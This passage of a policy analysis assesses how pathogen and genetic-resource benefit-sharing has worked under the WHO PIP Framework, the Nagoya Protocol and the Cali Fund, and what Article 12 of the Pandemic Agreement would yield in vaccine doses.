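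Separately from the contracts, the manufacturers that use the network pay the WHO a yearly *partnership contribution*. States set the total at half of the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010, and let the WHO divide it among the companies according to their nature and capacity. Most of the money pays for laboratories, surveillance and planning in countries where these are weak, and the WHO sets a small part aside for the next pandemic. In November 2024 the WHO put the contribution at $28 million a year, still half of the 2010 costs. The framework allows the sum to change with the running costs, but inflation has been reducing its real value.

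### What the framework has delivered

According to the WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* (2026), companies have paid $350 million under the framework, and the WHO has signed more than 100 contracts with outside users. The contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

The money is the part of the framework's benefits that has demonstrably arrived, and it has supported work in 86 countries. The head of Egypt's drug regulator, for example, credits it with helping the agency become the first in Africa to reach the WHO's third level of maturity for regulating both vaccines and medicines. The sums are modest, since even if all $350 million had gone to those 86 countries, each would have received about $4 million over some fourteen years. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat,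 Anne Huvos*, Huvos (2026) accepts that the funds are limited and says they supplement other sources. By spring 2010, the WHO valued the cash and goods that donors had offered against H1N1 at about $348 million. The framework has raised about as much as that one round of emergency appeals, but its money comes every year and without a pandemic to prompt it.

Nearly all the vaccine depends on the contracts with makers of vaccines and antivirals, which are a small share of the total. An undated breakdown in the WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 15 of these, 2 with makers of diagnostics and 76 with academic and research institutions. Of those 76 institutions, 29 have volunteered something useful, usually training. For example, the University of Siena hosted a workshop that taught laboratory quality and safety to 13 people from 12 countries, including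 Indonesia.

The WHO estimates that those 15 contracts secure roughly four times as much vaccine as was available in the H1N1 pandemic. If that means four times the 78 million doses it delivered then, the total would be a little over 300 million, or one dose each for about 4% of the world's population. People may need two doses against a strain that is new to them. The framework also called for a stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, filled by donations if possible, with 50 million for containing the first outbreaks and 100 million for developing countries. The WHO did not include such a stockpile in the achievements it listed for the anniversary.

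Nobody knows whether the WHO would receive the 300 million doses. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so no company has had to deliver vaccine to the WHO while its own government was demanding the same doses. The contracts are a clear advance on the pledges of 2009 because they are legally binding, disputes go to binding arbitration, and the WHO reviews its agreements with manufacturers at least every four years to keep them usable. But arbitration takes time, and vaccine awarded after a pandemic has ended is worth little.

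Clauses that get less attention than the percentages could matter a great deal. The model contract that states approved in 2011 left the parties to agree on liability, termination, governing law and *force majeure*, the clause that excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. A manufacturer whose government banned exports, as some governments did with Covid-19 vaccines, would very likely invoke it. A manufacturer also has contracts with other buyers, and in a pandemic all its customers would want their doses at once. In 2022 the drug company GSK renewed its agreement with the WHO, extended a stockpile contract with the United States and signed new ones with Canada and the European Union. Under these contracts it could provide at least 200 million doses to governments, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *GSK to supply Europe with 85mn pandemic flu vaccines*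 (2022).

Eccleston-Turner and Rourke doubt that the bargain is balanced. States accepted a standard contract for their viruses, whereas each company negotiates its own terms with the WHO, and those terms appear to be quite favourable to the company. They also worry that developing countries will plan for a pandemic assuming that the promised vaccine will arrive. By their account, the exchange of viruses already worked before the framework made it part of a trade. The anniversary totals do not show whether the framework has improved that exchange, because they cover money, products and contracts but not how many viruses states share or how quickly.

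The framework also causes problems by excluding seasonal flu, because national access laws can still apply to the viruses that manufacturers need for their yearly vaccines. In a 2022 statement to the WHO's executive board, IFPMA, the international federation of drug companies, and two other industry bodies complained that such laws were holding up influenza samples. They reported that in 2021 one manufacturer had lost 40% of its vaccine production capacity because it could not tell whether it was allowed to use the best strain. The industry has an obvious interest in fewer conditions on samples, but if the figure is right, legal uncertainty reduced the supply of vaccine.

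The same statement points to a different kind of gap. Generic manufacturers now supply most of the world's antivirals, but they can choose whether to sign a contract, while any company that wants pandemic virus samples must sign one. The WHO can require a contract only from companies that need something the network controls.

### The gap left by sequence data

Sequence data could put vaccine makers in that position too. The framework's definition of biological materials includes patients' specimens, viruses, RNA extracted from them and DNA copies of whole viral genes. It does not include the sequence itself, so a company that works only from downloaded sequences does not have to sign a contract.

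The negotiators knew about the problem but postponed settling it. In 2011 they agreed that laboratories in the network should share sequence data quickly with one another and with the laboratory that sent the sample. They noted that the use of public databases was growing and that some countries regarded publishing the data as sensitive. They asked the director-general to consult the advisory group on how to resolve the question.

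An expert group that reviewed the framework in 2016 recommended adding sequence data to the definition, but states have not done so. In May 2019 they closed a smaller gap by amending the contract for outside users. Some companies now have to sign it even if they use the biological materials only indirectly, according to the second edition of the WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*. During the debate, the United States insisted that the amendment did not extend benefit-sharing to the use of sequence data. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development* reported that Indonesia and Thailand wanted data and physical samples treated the same.

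The gap may be smaller than it looks for companies that have already signed. The vaccine options in the model contract apply to a share of a company's pandemic vaccine production and do not require the vaccine to come from a particular sample. A signatory that switched to working from sequences would therefore seem to owe the same percentage. The larger risks are that new companies never need a physical virus and so never sign, and that existing signatories demand easier terms at a four-yearly review once they can do without samples.

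Negotiators of the pandemic treaty then had to decide whether it should cover sequence data. Before those negotiations began, Piselli (2022) argued in *International Sharing of Pathogens and Genetic Sequence Data Under a Pandemic Treaty* that a narrow treaty would be easier to agree on but would leave in place many of the gaps that made a new treaty necessary.

### What Indonesia's refusal achieved

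The timing is good evidence that Indonesia's refusal opened the negotiation. States had shared influenza viruses for half a century without any agreement on benefits, and the Assembly ordered talks on one within about six months of Indonesia's decision. Rizk and colleagues also credit the decision with prompting the negotiation of the framework.

It is much harder to say how far the refusal shaped the outcome. By the time states met in October 2009, they had also watched poorer countries wait for H1N1 vaccine, which may have done as much as Indonesia's refusal to win support for a more predictable system. One case is not enough to tell whether the talks would have stalled without the pandemic, or whether the pandemic would have led to similar talks without Indonesia. Some of what Indonesia wanted was also already under way. By December 2009, it was one of eleven countries that had received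 money and technology for producing influenza vaccine under a WHO plan dating from 2006.

Indonesia also had advantages that another state might lack. It had the most human cases of the virus that health officials feared most, other countries were inclined to follow its example, and companies obtained their viruses through a network that the WHO could put conditions on. Brazil's experience with the Zika virus in 2016 was different. Its access laws held up the sharing of samples until the virus spread to Puerto Rico, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. American researchers could then collect it there without negotiating with Brazil.

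Even in the successful case, Indonesia secured no special reward by refusing. The WHO is to distribute vaccine according to risk and need, with priority for developing countries and especially those with cases, and Indonesia has no greater claim than any other country in the same position. That makes sense for a public health system, but it gives a self-interested state less reason to refuse. A deal that pays one government for keeping one AI model private would work differently, so the influenza case offers little evidence about how it would go.

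The WHO's members accepted the principle Indonesia had fought for, that states have sovereign rights over their biological resources, without limiting it to influenza. But the rules they wrote, which Indonesia helped to obtain, covered only a small group of influenza viruses. Access to every other human pathogen still depended on national law and on whatever terms a provider and a user could agree under the Convention and the Nagoya Protocol.

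## What the Nagoya Protocol has delivered since 2014

A country that wants benefits in return for sharing a virus not covered by the PIP Framework has to rely on its own laws and the Nagoya Protocol, as it would for a medicinal plant or a soil bacterium. The deals that countries describe under the Protocol mostly involve plants, but they are still the best evidence of what happens when countries bargain individually over genetic material. The Protocol came into force in October 2014, so there has been time for benefits to arrive.

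### From permit to checkpoint

Suppose a German cosmetics company wants to make a cream from a plant that grows in Cameroon. It first asks Cameroon's government for prior informed consent, which lasts one year. In that year it negotiates a contract with whoever provides the plant, which has to include terms for sharing the benefits. Once it has both, it can get a permit.

The details of this procedure come from *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), a note by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). The order varies between countries. In Malta, the contract itself is the permit. Prices vary too. One Ethiopian agreement set an upfront payment of $50,000, a licence fee of $2,000 a year and a royalty of 3.5% of net profits. If the product made a net profit of $1 million a year, the royalty would be $35,000 a year. Over two years,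 royalties would total $70,000, compared with $54,000 from the upfront payment and licence fees. A provider that hopes for a real share of a successful product therefore depends mainly on the royalty, which is the least certain part of the contract.

Cameroon then publishes the permit in an online register, the Access and Benefit-Sharing Clearing-House, where it becomes an *internationally recognised certificate of compliance*. The certificate shows officials in other countries that the company obtained the plant legally.

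The last step takes place in Germany. A *checkpoint* is an office, usually in the user's country, that collects information about where genetic material came from and whether the user had permission. In the European Union, researchers declare this information when they do the research, and companies declare it at the final stage of developing a product. The checkpoint should then pass the information to Cameroon, which may otherwise never learn that its plant was used in a cream.

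Cameroon controls the permit and the certificate, but it depends on German officials to ask the right questions and report the answers after the plant has left the country.

### How much of this system exists

The secretariat wrote its analysis for the second review of the Protocol, which the parties had scheduled for their October 2026 meeting in Yerevan, Armenia. It used the first national reports from 96 parties, which were all it had received by 9 March 2026. For the other 46 parties, it relied on the online register, national biodiversity plans and reports to the Convention.

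These figures come from governments' reports on their own performance. Governments could answer many questions with "yes", "yes, to some extent" or "no", and the secretariat noticed that they used different criteria to choose an answer. Of the 110 parties with measures on access and benefit-sharing, for example, only 66 said they had all the measures they needed. The figures are better evidence of which laws and offices exist than of how well they work.

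| Step | Parties in February 2018 (of 105) | Parties in March 2026 (of 142) |
|---|---|---|
| Has some access and benefit-sharing measures | 75 (71%) | 110 (78%) |
| Has issued permits or an equivalent | 19 (18%) | 64 (45%) |
| Has published certificates of compliance | 12 (11%) | 34 (24%) |
| Has at least one checkpoint | 29 (27%) | 65 (46%) |
| Has passed on checkpoint information through the register | 9 (9%) | 15 (10%) |

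Countries have made the most progress on the steps that a provider controls. The share of parties issuing permits has more than doubled, although some of those permits are ordinary export papers unrelated to benefit-sharing. The share passing on information from checkpoints has hardly changed. Only 33 parties have a checkpoint that has received any information from users.

The small number of checkpoints is less of a problem than it seems, because many of the companies that use foreign genetic material are in Europe, and almost every party in Western Europe has a checkpoint. Most of the parties without one are elsewhere, including 65% of African parties and 74% of those in Asia and the Pacific. But the United States, which has a very large biotechnology industry, has joined neither the Convention nor the Protocol.

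The CBD Secretariat describes the level of identified non-compliance as very low, since only 19 parties had dealt with any cases. But so few checkpoints are working that this is weak evidence of how often users break the rules. Germany's experience is more informative because its officials do carry out checks. They found several users who could not show consent or a contract, fined two of them, and let the others obtain their documents afterwards. In other cases, officials asked the provider country whether its law applied and got no reply. They had to drop those proceedings even though someone may have broken the law, so a provider country can lose its claim by failing to reply.

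### The money

Twenty-eight parties reported receiving money for access to their genetic resources. The 23 that specified the amounts received about $53 million in total. This includes payments for traditional knowledge, such as a community's knowledge of a plant's medical uses. India received $34.6 million of the total, Costa Rica $5.3 million and South Africa $4.6 million. Ten countries received less than $100,000 each.

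The total is an estimate. Some governments gave different amounts in different reports, so the secretariat took the midpoint between the lowest and highest readings of the data. South Africa left out money that companies paid directly to the people who harvest plants, and South Korea keeps its figures confidential to protect trade secrets. The true sum is probably somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

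A separate count gives nearly the same result. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at Covington & Burling, went through 103 national reports and found that 22 countries had received about $54 million altogether. Van Vooren represents the drug industry in the pandemic treaty talks, so the count needed checking against the official one. The lawyers' 22 countries are very close in number to the 23 that gave amounts in the secretariat's count, though fewer than its total of 28. The secretariat also used reports to the Convention, which the lawyers did not. Both counts rely mainly on the same governments' statements, so their agreement shows only that the lawyers added up the figures fairly. The lawyers' total also includes $2 million that Brazil collected over about 25 years, with more than half of that period falling before the Protocol came into force.

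The lawyers calculate that the 22 countries together received about $6.2 million a year. India received $4.2 million of that, or about a third of a cent per inhabitant. The PIP Framework has raised $350 million over a similar period, more than six times what countries report from all their other genetic resources. That money goes to the WHO rather than to the countries that supplied the viruses, so a provider state may not see the two as equivalent. But the WHO collects it from manufacturers every year, while each country under the Protocol has to find its own users and negotiate with them.

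The sums are small partly because most permits are for non-commercial research. Only 17 parties said they had issued both commercial and non-commercial permits. Access fees and upfront payments are the most common kind of monetary benefit, reported by 22 parties. Only 12 reported milestone payments, royalties or licence fees, which give the provider a share in a product's success.

This is partly because years can pass between a permit and a sale. The CBD Secretariat expects benefits to spread as more countries get their systems working, but Costa Rica's longer experience gives some reason for doubt. It began making deals in the 1990s, mainly with drug companies, and says they have not produced significant benefits. It has done better in the past decade with cosmetics, herbal medicines and food supplements, which reach the market sooner. A vaccine made during an outbreak can also reach the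 market quickly, so slow drug development is not a strong reason to expect little from pathogen deals. The difficulty with those deals is getting the vaccine when everyone else wants it too.

Peru set the rate for using traditional knowledge at 15% of net sales. Users considered this too high, and Peru thinks that may be why it has struggled to reach agreements.

### Training, research and jobs

Benefits other than money have reached more countries. Fifty-nine parties reported receiving some, usually shared research results, joint publications or training, and 32 reported access to technology. Partner institutions trained Malawian researchers in genome analysis and paid for several to take doctorates. In India, 395 access approvals since 2017 have included training or other capacity-building. An Ethiopian project based on East African sandalwood created over 130 permanent jobs and paid for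 the electricity that pumps water to a village around the clock.

It is hard to know how much of this the Protocol caused, because scientists who work abroad often publish with local colleagues and train local students anyway, and the reports do not compare countries that have access rules with similar countries that lack them. Still, a provider can receive these benefits at the start of a project, before anyone knows whether the material is valuable. For a country with weak laboratories, they may be worth more than a royalty that may never come. But they do not replace vaccines in a pandemic, and the main categories of benefit in the national reports do not include medicines or vaccines.

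### What compliance costs

Companies may spend more on following the rules than provider countries receive. Van Vooren and Gevrenova estimate that a large company spends between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year on compliance, and that a few companies spend over $10 million. They attribute the cost to following more than a hundred national laws and tracking material through every stage of research.

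They base these estimates on their own legal practice, which advises companies on compliance, and do not give the underlying data. But the comparison would hold even if the estimates were much too high. If large companies each spent only $500,000 a year, 13 of them would together spend more than all 22 countries received.

Running the system also costs provider states money. Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration between 2020 and May 2025, about 16% of everything Brazil had reported collecting. That excludes the cost of reviewing applications and enforcing the law. A small scheme can still pass on most of its income. Bhutan received $35,539 for access to traditional knowledge and paid $29,096 of that directly to the communities concerned.

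### Delays to health work

In health work, the larger worry is delay. Article 8(b) of the Protocol requires countries to pay due regard to emergencies that threaten health, and lets them consider the need for quick access and quick sharing of benefits. According to the secretariat, 81 parties have paid regard to such emergencies in some way, but only 42 have considered that need. France has gone further and exempts material that laboratories collect to prevent and control serious risks to human health. A country can therefore belong to the Protocol without making its laboratories negotiate over each dangerous virus, but most countries have not written a rule as clear as France's.

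The two best examples of delay are the Zika samples that Brazil's access laws held up and the flu vaccine manufacturer that, by the drug industry's account, lost capacity because of legal uncertainty. The second involves a single unnamed company, but Germany's unanswered enquiries make it easier to believe. A vaccine maker that asks whether it may use a strain can presumably also get no reply. Seasonal flu vaccine takes about six months to produce, so even a few weeks' wait could force the manufacturer to use a worse strain or make less.

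Defenders of access rules reply that many delays have other causes, and the national reports partly support them. In some countries, one person answers enquiries from abroad, follows the international negotiations and runs the national system. Governments also report high staff turnover and a shortage of people who understand both genetics and contracts. A sample may therefore be late because an office is understaffed, not because anyone is holding out for better terms. More staff or a standard contract could fix that without taking away the country's right to benefits. Samples of dangerous viruses also have to meet transport safety rules and clear customs, whether or not an access law applies. Whatever the cause, the laboratory still has to wait for the virus, and a country that requires permits but cannot process them gains nothing from the delay.

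Defenders of the Protocol also reply that critics count only one side's losses. A study can measure how many days a vaccine maker waited for a sample, but it usually does not value the months that the country supplying the sample waited for vaccine. This is a fair objection to judging the rules by speed alone. It would be a stronger defence if the Protocol had brought those countries vaccine, but the national reports give little sign that it has.

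The MERS dispute complicates the claim that national control slows science. No access law delayed the sample sent from Saudi Arabia to the Netherlands, and the Saudi government objected only afterwards, to what the Dutch centre had done with the virus. So a laboratory already controlled access to the virus, and the dispute was over who should have that control.

The Protocol was not yet in force, and it might not have helped. European law now requires researchers to check that they obtained material in line with the provider country's access rules. Under that requirement, the Dutch centre would have had to ask whether Saudi law required the state's consent. If it did, the Saudi government could have set terms on patents and on passing the virus to other laboratories. If not, the check would have changed nothing. Only 74 of the Protocol's 142 parties report that they require consent, and 21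 have decided not to require it.

### Sequence data as a way round the Protocol

When a German company downloads the genome of a Cameroonian microbe from an open database, there may be no certificate for a checkpoint to inspect. Cameroon can extend its law to sequence data, but it will struggle to find out who has used the data. Of the 22 countries in the lawyers' count, 14 have laws that cover sequence data as well as physical material, including India, Brazil, Costa Rica and South Africa. The three biggest earners are among the 14, but this does not show that any of their money came from sequences.

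Even with perfect tracing, bilateral deals would be hard to apply to a product that draws on samples from many countries. Suppose a researcher compares 5,000 virus genomes from 60 countries to find a part of the virus that rarely changes, and a company bases a vaccine on it. The researcher could need 60 permits, and the company would have to decide how much of its profit each country had earned. That would be difficult because a genome the researcher rejected may have been as useful as the one that went into the vaccine.

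In 2022, the Convention's parties agreed to handle sequence data through a shared system, and in 2024 they set out how it would work. Under this *multilateral mechanism*, companies pay into the Cali Fund instead of negotiating with each country. CBD's *The Cali Fund launches in the margins of the resumed session* announced the fund in February 2025. In their 2024 decision, the parties call on companies in sectors that benefit directly or indirectly from sequence data to contribute according to their size. The call is aimed at companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.

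The suggested contribution is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. The two are equal when profit is 10% of revenue, so a company with a higher margin would prefer to pay on revenue. For example, a drug company with sales of $10 billion and a profit of $2 billion would pay $20 million based on profit or $10 million based on revenue. Neither amount depends on which sequences the company used or where they came from, so the sequences don't need to be traced.

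The system also removes the link between what a country supplies and what it receives. In the formula that negotiators discussed in 2026, half of the money would go to governments of developing countries and countries in transition from planned economies. The fund would divide 70% of that half according to a biodiversity index, 20% equally and 10% according to income. The other half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities. A country would gain nothing by sharing more sequences or by threatening to withhold them. This would help if the aim is open science, but it would offer little to a government that wants to be paid for a particular virus.

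### An almost empty fund

Planning documents for the fund mentioned possibly raising $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026, twenty months after its launch, the fund had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British company Prozomix had paid $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM $1,085 and the British company TierraViva AI $1,000. Two others had pledged a further $3,571.

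At a rate of 0.1% of revenue, sales of about $7 million would produce a contribution of $7,085. If the three companies paid at that rate, all three are far below the size at which the parties expected companies to contribute. The large companies the fund was designed for had paid nothing.

The payments are voluntary. The 2024 decision only invites governments to encourage them, and Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet told the news agency AFP that no country had passed or was discussing a law to do so. Juliette Landry of the Paris think tank IDDRI said a company may wonder why it should contribute when its competitors do not. This free-rider problem is harder to overcome here than in the smallpox campaign because a company that pays gets very little in return.

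Vishaish Uppal of the conservation group WWF-India said companies seem mainly concerned about whether there are safeguards on how the fund will use their money. Companies also want assurance that they will not pay twice. A contributor is supposed to receive a certificate, but a country whose own law covers sequence data might still demand a separate permit and payment. The drug industry's federation argues that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how researchers use data to discover medicines. These objections may be sincere as well as convenient. According to Van Vooren, who represents industry on the fund's steering committee, and Gevrenova, a study for the Convention's secretariat estimated that the mechanism could raise between $5 million and $1 billion a year, with the higher figure possible only if the rules are clear and payment frees companies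 from national claims. Even the lowest estimate is about 700 times what the fund had received.

### What governments did about it in 2026

The parties to the Convention discussed the fund in Yerevan in the last two weeks of October. Near the end, the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* asked ministers whether to start operating the fund fully now or wait until they had refined its rules. They also had to consider whether a company should pay on all its revenue or could choose to count only revenue from products that use sequence data. The narrower option would again require working out which products use the data, though it sounds fairer to companies.

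The president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates of 1% and 0.1% and left payment by product for further study. A new working group would develop the rules before the next conference, if funding was available. Meanwhile, the steering committee could issue annual certificates on a trial basis and start distributing money early, but only once the fund held $150 million. Reaching that amount at 0.1% of revenue would require contributions on $150 billion of sales.

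The draft did not settle whether companies could have to pay twice. It stated that the mechanism would not affect national access and benefit-sharing measures, so a certificate would not by itself protect a company from a claim under Indian or Brazilian law. The draft contained only a request that governments describe what they would need to do to recognise the certificates.

Governments approved all the major negotiating texts at the conference, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), and will meet next in Quito in 2028. A compromise on national claims will be difficult because some groups want the opposite of what companies want. The CBD Alliance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), made on behalf of civil society groups, warned that the mechanism must not become a way to commercialise the South's genetic resources without prior informed consent. Companies have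 little reason to pay into a common fund if countries can still refuse consent for each use. But if countries give up that right before the money arrives, they will lose a claim on particular users, though a weak one, in return for a share of a nearly empty fund.

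## What the Pandemic Agreement promises in exchange for pathogens

Under the Pandemic Agreement, vaccine makers would owe the WHO part of their output during an emergency, whereas the Cali Fund relies on companies to pay from their revenue or profit afterwards. The difference matters because poorer countries' main problem in 2021 was getting Covid-19 vaccines too late.

### Covid-19 vaccine and the Omicron travel bans

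*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 1 October 2021, high-income and upper-middle-income countries had given more than 100 vaccine doses per 100 inhabitants. Lower-middle-income countries had given slightly more than 40, and low-income countries 3.6.

The WHO, CEPI and the vaccine alliance Gavi had set up a joint purchasing scheme, COVAX, to prevent this. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered 957 million (Pushkaran, Chattu and Narayanan, 2024, *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*). In September 2021, Gavi (2021) reported that COVAX had raised more than $10 billion and held legally binding commitments for up to 4.5 billion doses, but had delivered only 240 million.

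In DispatchLIVE's *Covax slashes vaccine delivery target* (2021), Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, gave several reasons, including restrictions on exports from the Serum Institute of India, rich countries buying up the early supply, slow approval of two vaccines, and problems at Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's factories. COVAX had also started late. Between October 2020 and May 2021, the European Union bought around 2 billion doses, while COVAX, by Pushkaran and colleagues' count, bought almost nothing in comparison.

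The delay probably caused many deaths. Gozzi and colleagues modelled twenty low-income and lower-middle-income countries over the year to October 2021. They estimate that these countries would have avoided between 54% and 94% of their Covid-19 deaths if they had vaccinated at the American rate. If they had started on the same date as the United States but received no extra doses, they would still have avoided between 6% and 50%. The higher figures assume that each country could have used the vaccine as fast as it arrived. This is doubtful, since Pushkaran and colleagues note that 58% of immunisation centres in Nigeria had no electricity.

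Southern Africa had a different complaint in November 2021, when it reported a new variant and then bore most of the resulting travel restrictions. South Africa told the WHO on 24 November that its scientists had found the variant, later named Omicron. Two days later at least 23 countries had travel restrictions in place, according to *Determining Gaps in Publicly Shared SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Data*. The United States barred non-citizens who had recently been in any of eight southern African countries, according to the American public health report *SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.529 (Omicron) Variant*. By then laboratories in 38 countries on five continents had collected samples that turned out to contain Omicron, but governments could not have known this because only three countries had published any Omicron sequences.

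Researchers disagree about whether such bans help. *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* finds that they generally came too late to stop new variants from spreading. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* finds that they can benefit public health, but warns that they may also discourage countries from reporting what they discover. South Africa lost tourists, and the promised return for sharing came slowly. According to *The End of the Beginning*, patients in southern Africa were often the last to receive the vaccines that companies had adapted to Omicron using the region's early data.

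### What Article 12 requires

The PABS system in Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement covers both pathogen materials and "sequence information". In principle, this closes the gap the PIP Framework left for companies that work only from downloaded data.

The article's first paragraph calls for the rapid sharing of pathogens and, "on an equal footing", the rapid and fair sharing of benefits. The influenza negotiators used the same phrase, which gives the two equal rank. Pathogens and benefits still cannot be exchanged at the same moment, because there is no vaccine when the first sample arrives, and the article does not provide for a state to hold back a sample until it has received doses. The second paragraph offers some protection by requiring every part of the system to start operating at the same time, so richer countries cannot get the sharing of viruses running first and leave the benefits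 for later.

Article 12 requires the annex to contain provisions on rapid sharing, but does not itself directly oblige a state to send a virus. Any duty or deadline will have to come from the annex. The annex must also ensure that each state reviews its own access laws, so that a company does not face a second set of conditions on the same virus, but a state only has to change those laws as it "deems appropriate".

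The WHO's role is clearer. It will coordinate the system, sign contracts with manufacturers and distribute what they supply according to public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

Companies cannot join a treaty, so the article applies to them through those contracts. In a pandemic emergency, each *participating manufacturer* must give the WHO rapid access "targeting 20%" of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests for the pathogen responsible. As part of that share, it must donate at least 10% of its production. It reserves the rest of the share for the WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility depending on the manufacturer's nature and capacity.

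The 20% is therefore a target, and only the 10% is a minimum. The online magazine Think Global Health overstated the commitment when it reported that manufacturers must make "at least 20%" available. The minimum is still firmer than anything in the PIP Framework, which lets a vaccine maker sell doses to the WHO and donate none.

These percentages apply only in a *pandemic emergency*, narrowly defined as an international public health emergency that meets four further conditions. The disease must be spreading widely between states, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, though a high risk of any of these is enough to meet that condition. It must also require rapid, coordinated international action.

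| Situation | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|
| Pandemic emergency | Access to a target of 20% of real-time production, with at least 10% donated |
| Public health emergency of international concern | Benefit-sharing provisions in the annex, including "options" for access, with no percentage |
| Other public health risks and events | Options in the annex for rapid access to products that are already available |

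An outbreak could kill thousands of people without ever meeting all four conditions. Whether an outbreak such as Bundibugyo in the Democratic Republic of the Congo met them would depend more on the risk of wide international spread than on the number of deaths. A country that supplies samples of a deadly but local virus therefore cannot count on the 20%, although it may need vaccine more urgently than any other country.

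The article is even vaguer about technology. Contracts are to include options for training, joint research and licences that would let manufacturers in developing countries make the products. Other transfers of technology are to happen "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken, so a company can decline to share its manufacturing methods.

### What the annex has to settle

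A footnote leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex. Until negotiators agree on that definition, nobody can tell which companies will owe 20% of their production, or whether a company could use the system's viruses without becoming a participating manufacturer.

The annex must also define which pathogens the system covers and what counts as their materials and sequence information. It has to set the terms on which laboratories get access and the size of companies' annual payments. Negotiators have to provide for both open access to the data and tracing of its use, although anonymous downloads make tracing very hard. Article 12 also leaves open how low a price has to be to count as affordable. These are large gaps, and negotiators still disagree about several of them.

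Once the annex is ready and the agreement is open for signature, states still have to ratify it under their own laws. It enters into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. Greenup and Morich (2025) note in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* that this could take years. If a pandemic emergency begins before then, states have only the WHO's resolution adopting the agreement, which urges them to apply the relevant provisions voluntarily.

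A state that joins can give notice of withdrawal only two years after the agreement takes effect for it, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. A government that regretted joining when a pandemic broke out could therefore remain bound for at least the first year of the emergency. It could, however, have limited its obligations in advance through reservations, which the agreement permits unless they are incompatible with the agreement's object and purpose.

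### What 100 million doses a month would yield

Suppose a pandemic emergency begins and a participating manufacturer is making 100 million doses of vaccine a month.

| | At the minimum | At the target |
|---|---|---|
| Donated to the WHO each month | 10 million | 10 million |
| Reserved for the WHO at affordable prices each month | none | 10 million |
| Available to other buyers each month | 90 million | 80 million |
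| WHO's total over six months | 60 million | 120 million |

The WHO still has to find money for the reserved doses. At an assumed $5 each, 10 million doses would cost $50 million a month. If the WHO could not pay in time, it would receive close to the minimum share. A manufacturer could also argue that it had the capacity to reserve only another 2%, which would give the WHO 12 million doses a month.

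Global production of Covid-19 vaccines had reached about 12 billion doses by the end of 2021, according to the American think tank Brookings. If these percentages had applied and every manufacturer had taken part from the start, the WHO would have received about 1.2 billion doses at the minimum and 2.4 billion at the target. Even the minimum would have exceeded COVAX's actual deliveries by about a quarter.

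That calculation depends heavily on participation. To match COVAX's 957 million doses, participating companies would have needed to account for about 80% of world production at the minimum rate, or about 40% at the full 20% rate.

The target also would not have brought equal access. About 4 billion people live in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. If they had received all 2.4 billion doses, they would have had 60 doses per 100 people by the end of 2021, well below what richer countries had already given by October. Those 60 doses would have been a great improvement for a low-income country, and poorer countries could have bought more vaccine elsewhere. But a scheme that gives about half the world's people a claim on a fifth of production cannot by itself make access equal.

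### If a government bans exports

Suppose the manufacturer's only factory is in a country that bans vaccine exports for three of those six months. At the minimum rate, the WHO would receive 30 million doses on time instead of 60 million. The company could not lawfully ship the rest on time, and a force majeure clause would probably excuse the delay.

COVAX faced this problem in 2021. It relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India and lost that supply when infections surged in India. COVAX expected to be 190 million doses short by the end of June, according to its statement in India Medtoday's *COVAX issues joint statement on vaccine delivery*.

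The agreement does not forbid export bans. In Article 14, its parties only recognise that emergency trade measures should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary, and a government could claim that its ban meets that description. Under Article 12, the annex should also provide for the system to operate in a way that makes export easier.

An early draft went somewhat further. *'Equity' in the Pandemic Treaty*, a 2023 law article by Hampton, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues, describes a proposed option under which countries with factories would commit to helping manufacturers ship products to the WHO on an agreed schedule. It was one of several possible benefits, not a duty on every state, and Article 12 as adopted contains no such commitment.

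Enforcement is also weak. A future mechanism to help states implement the agreement must be "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. If two governments disagree about an export ban, they can go to arbitration only if both consent in writing.

The danger is greater because so few places make vaccines. González, in *One year of exporting COVID-19 vaccines*, reports that the European Union, China and the United States supplied 87% of the doses exported in 2021. Only nine economies, counting the European Union as one, made the vaccines' main ingredient. Building factories elsewhere would help more than better wording in the agreement, since a ban in one country would stop a smaller part of the supply. The agreement also calls for this, and in 2022 the WHO selected six African countries to receive mRNA vaccine technology. But new factories take time to build, and in an emergency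 their host governments may also want to keep the vaccine.

### If companies or a large producer stay out

A manufacturer might decide it does not need the system. Health Policy Watch describes the 20% as a condition for manufacturers that want to take part, and Hampton and colleagues argue that nobody can make such an international scheme compulsory, because companies are free to get what they need outside it.

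The influenza system failed to enforce its contract rule even on some companies that did use its viruses. Hampton and colleagues found in the WHO's tracking records that three manufacturers received 54 virus samples between 2012 and 2014 without having signed the required contract, and none of them had signed one by 2023. A similar rule will be much harder to enforce for sequence data, which no one has to pack and ship.

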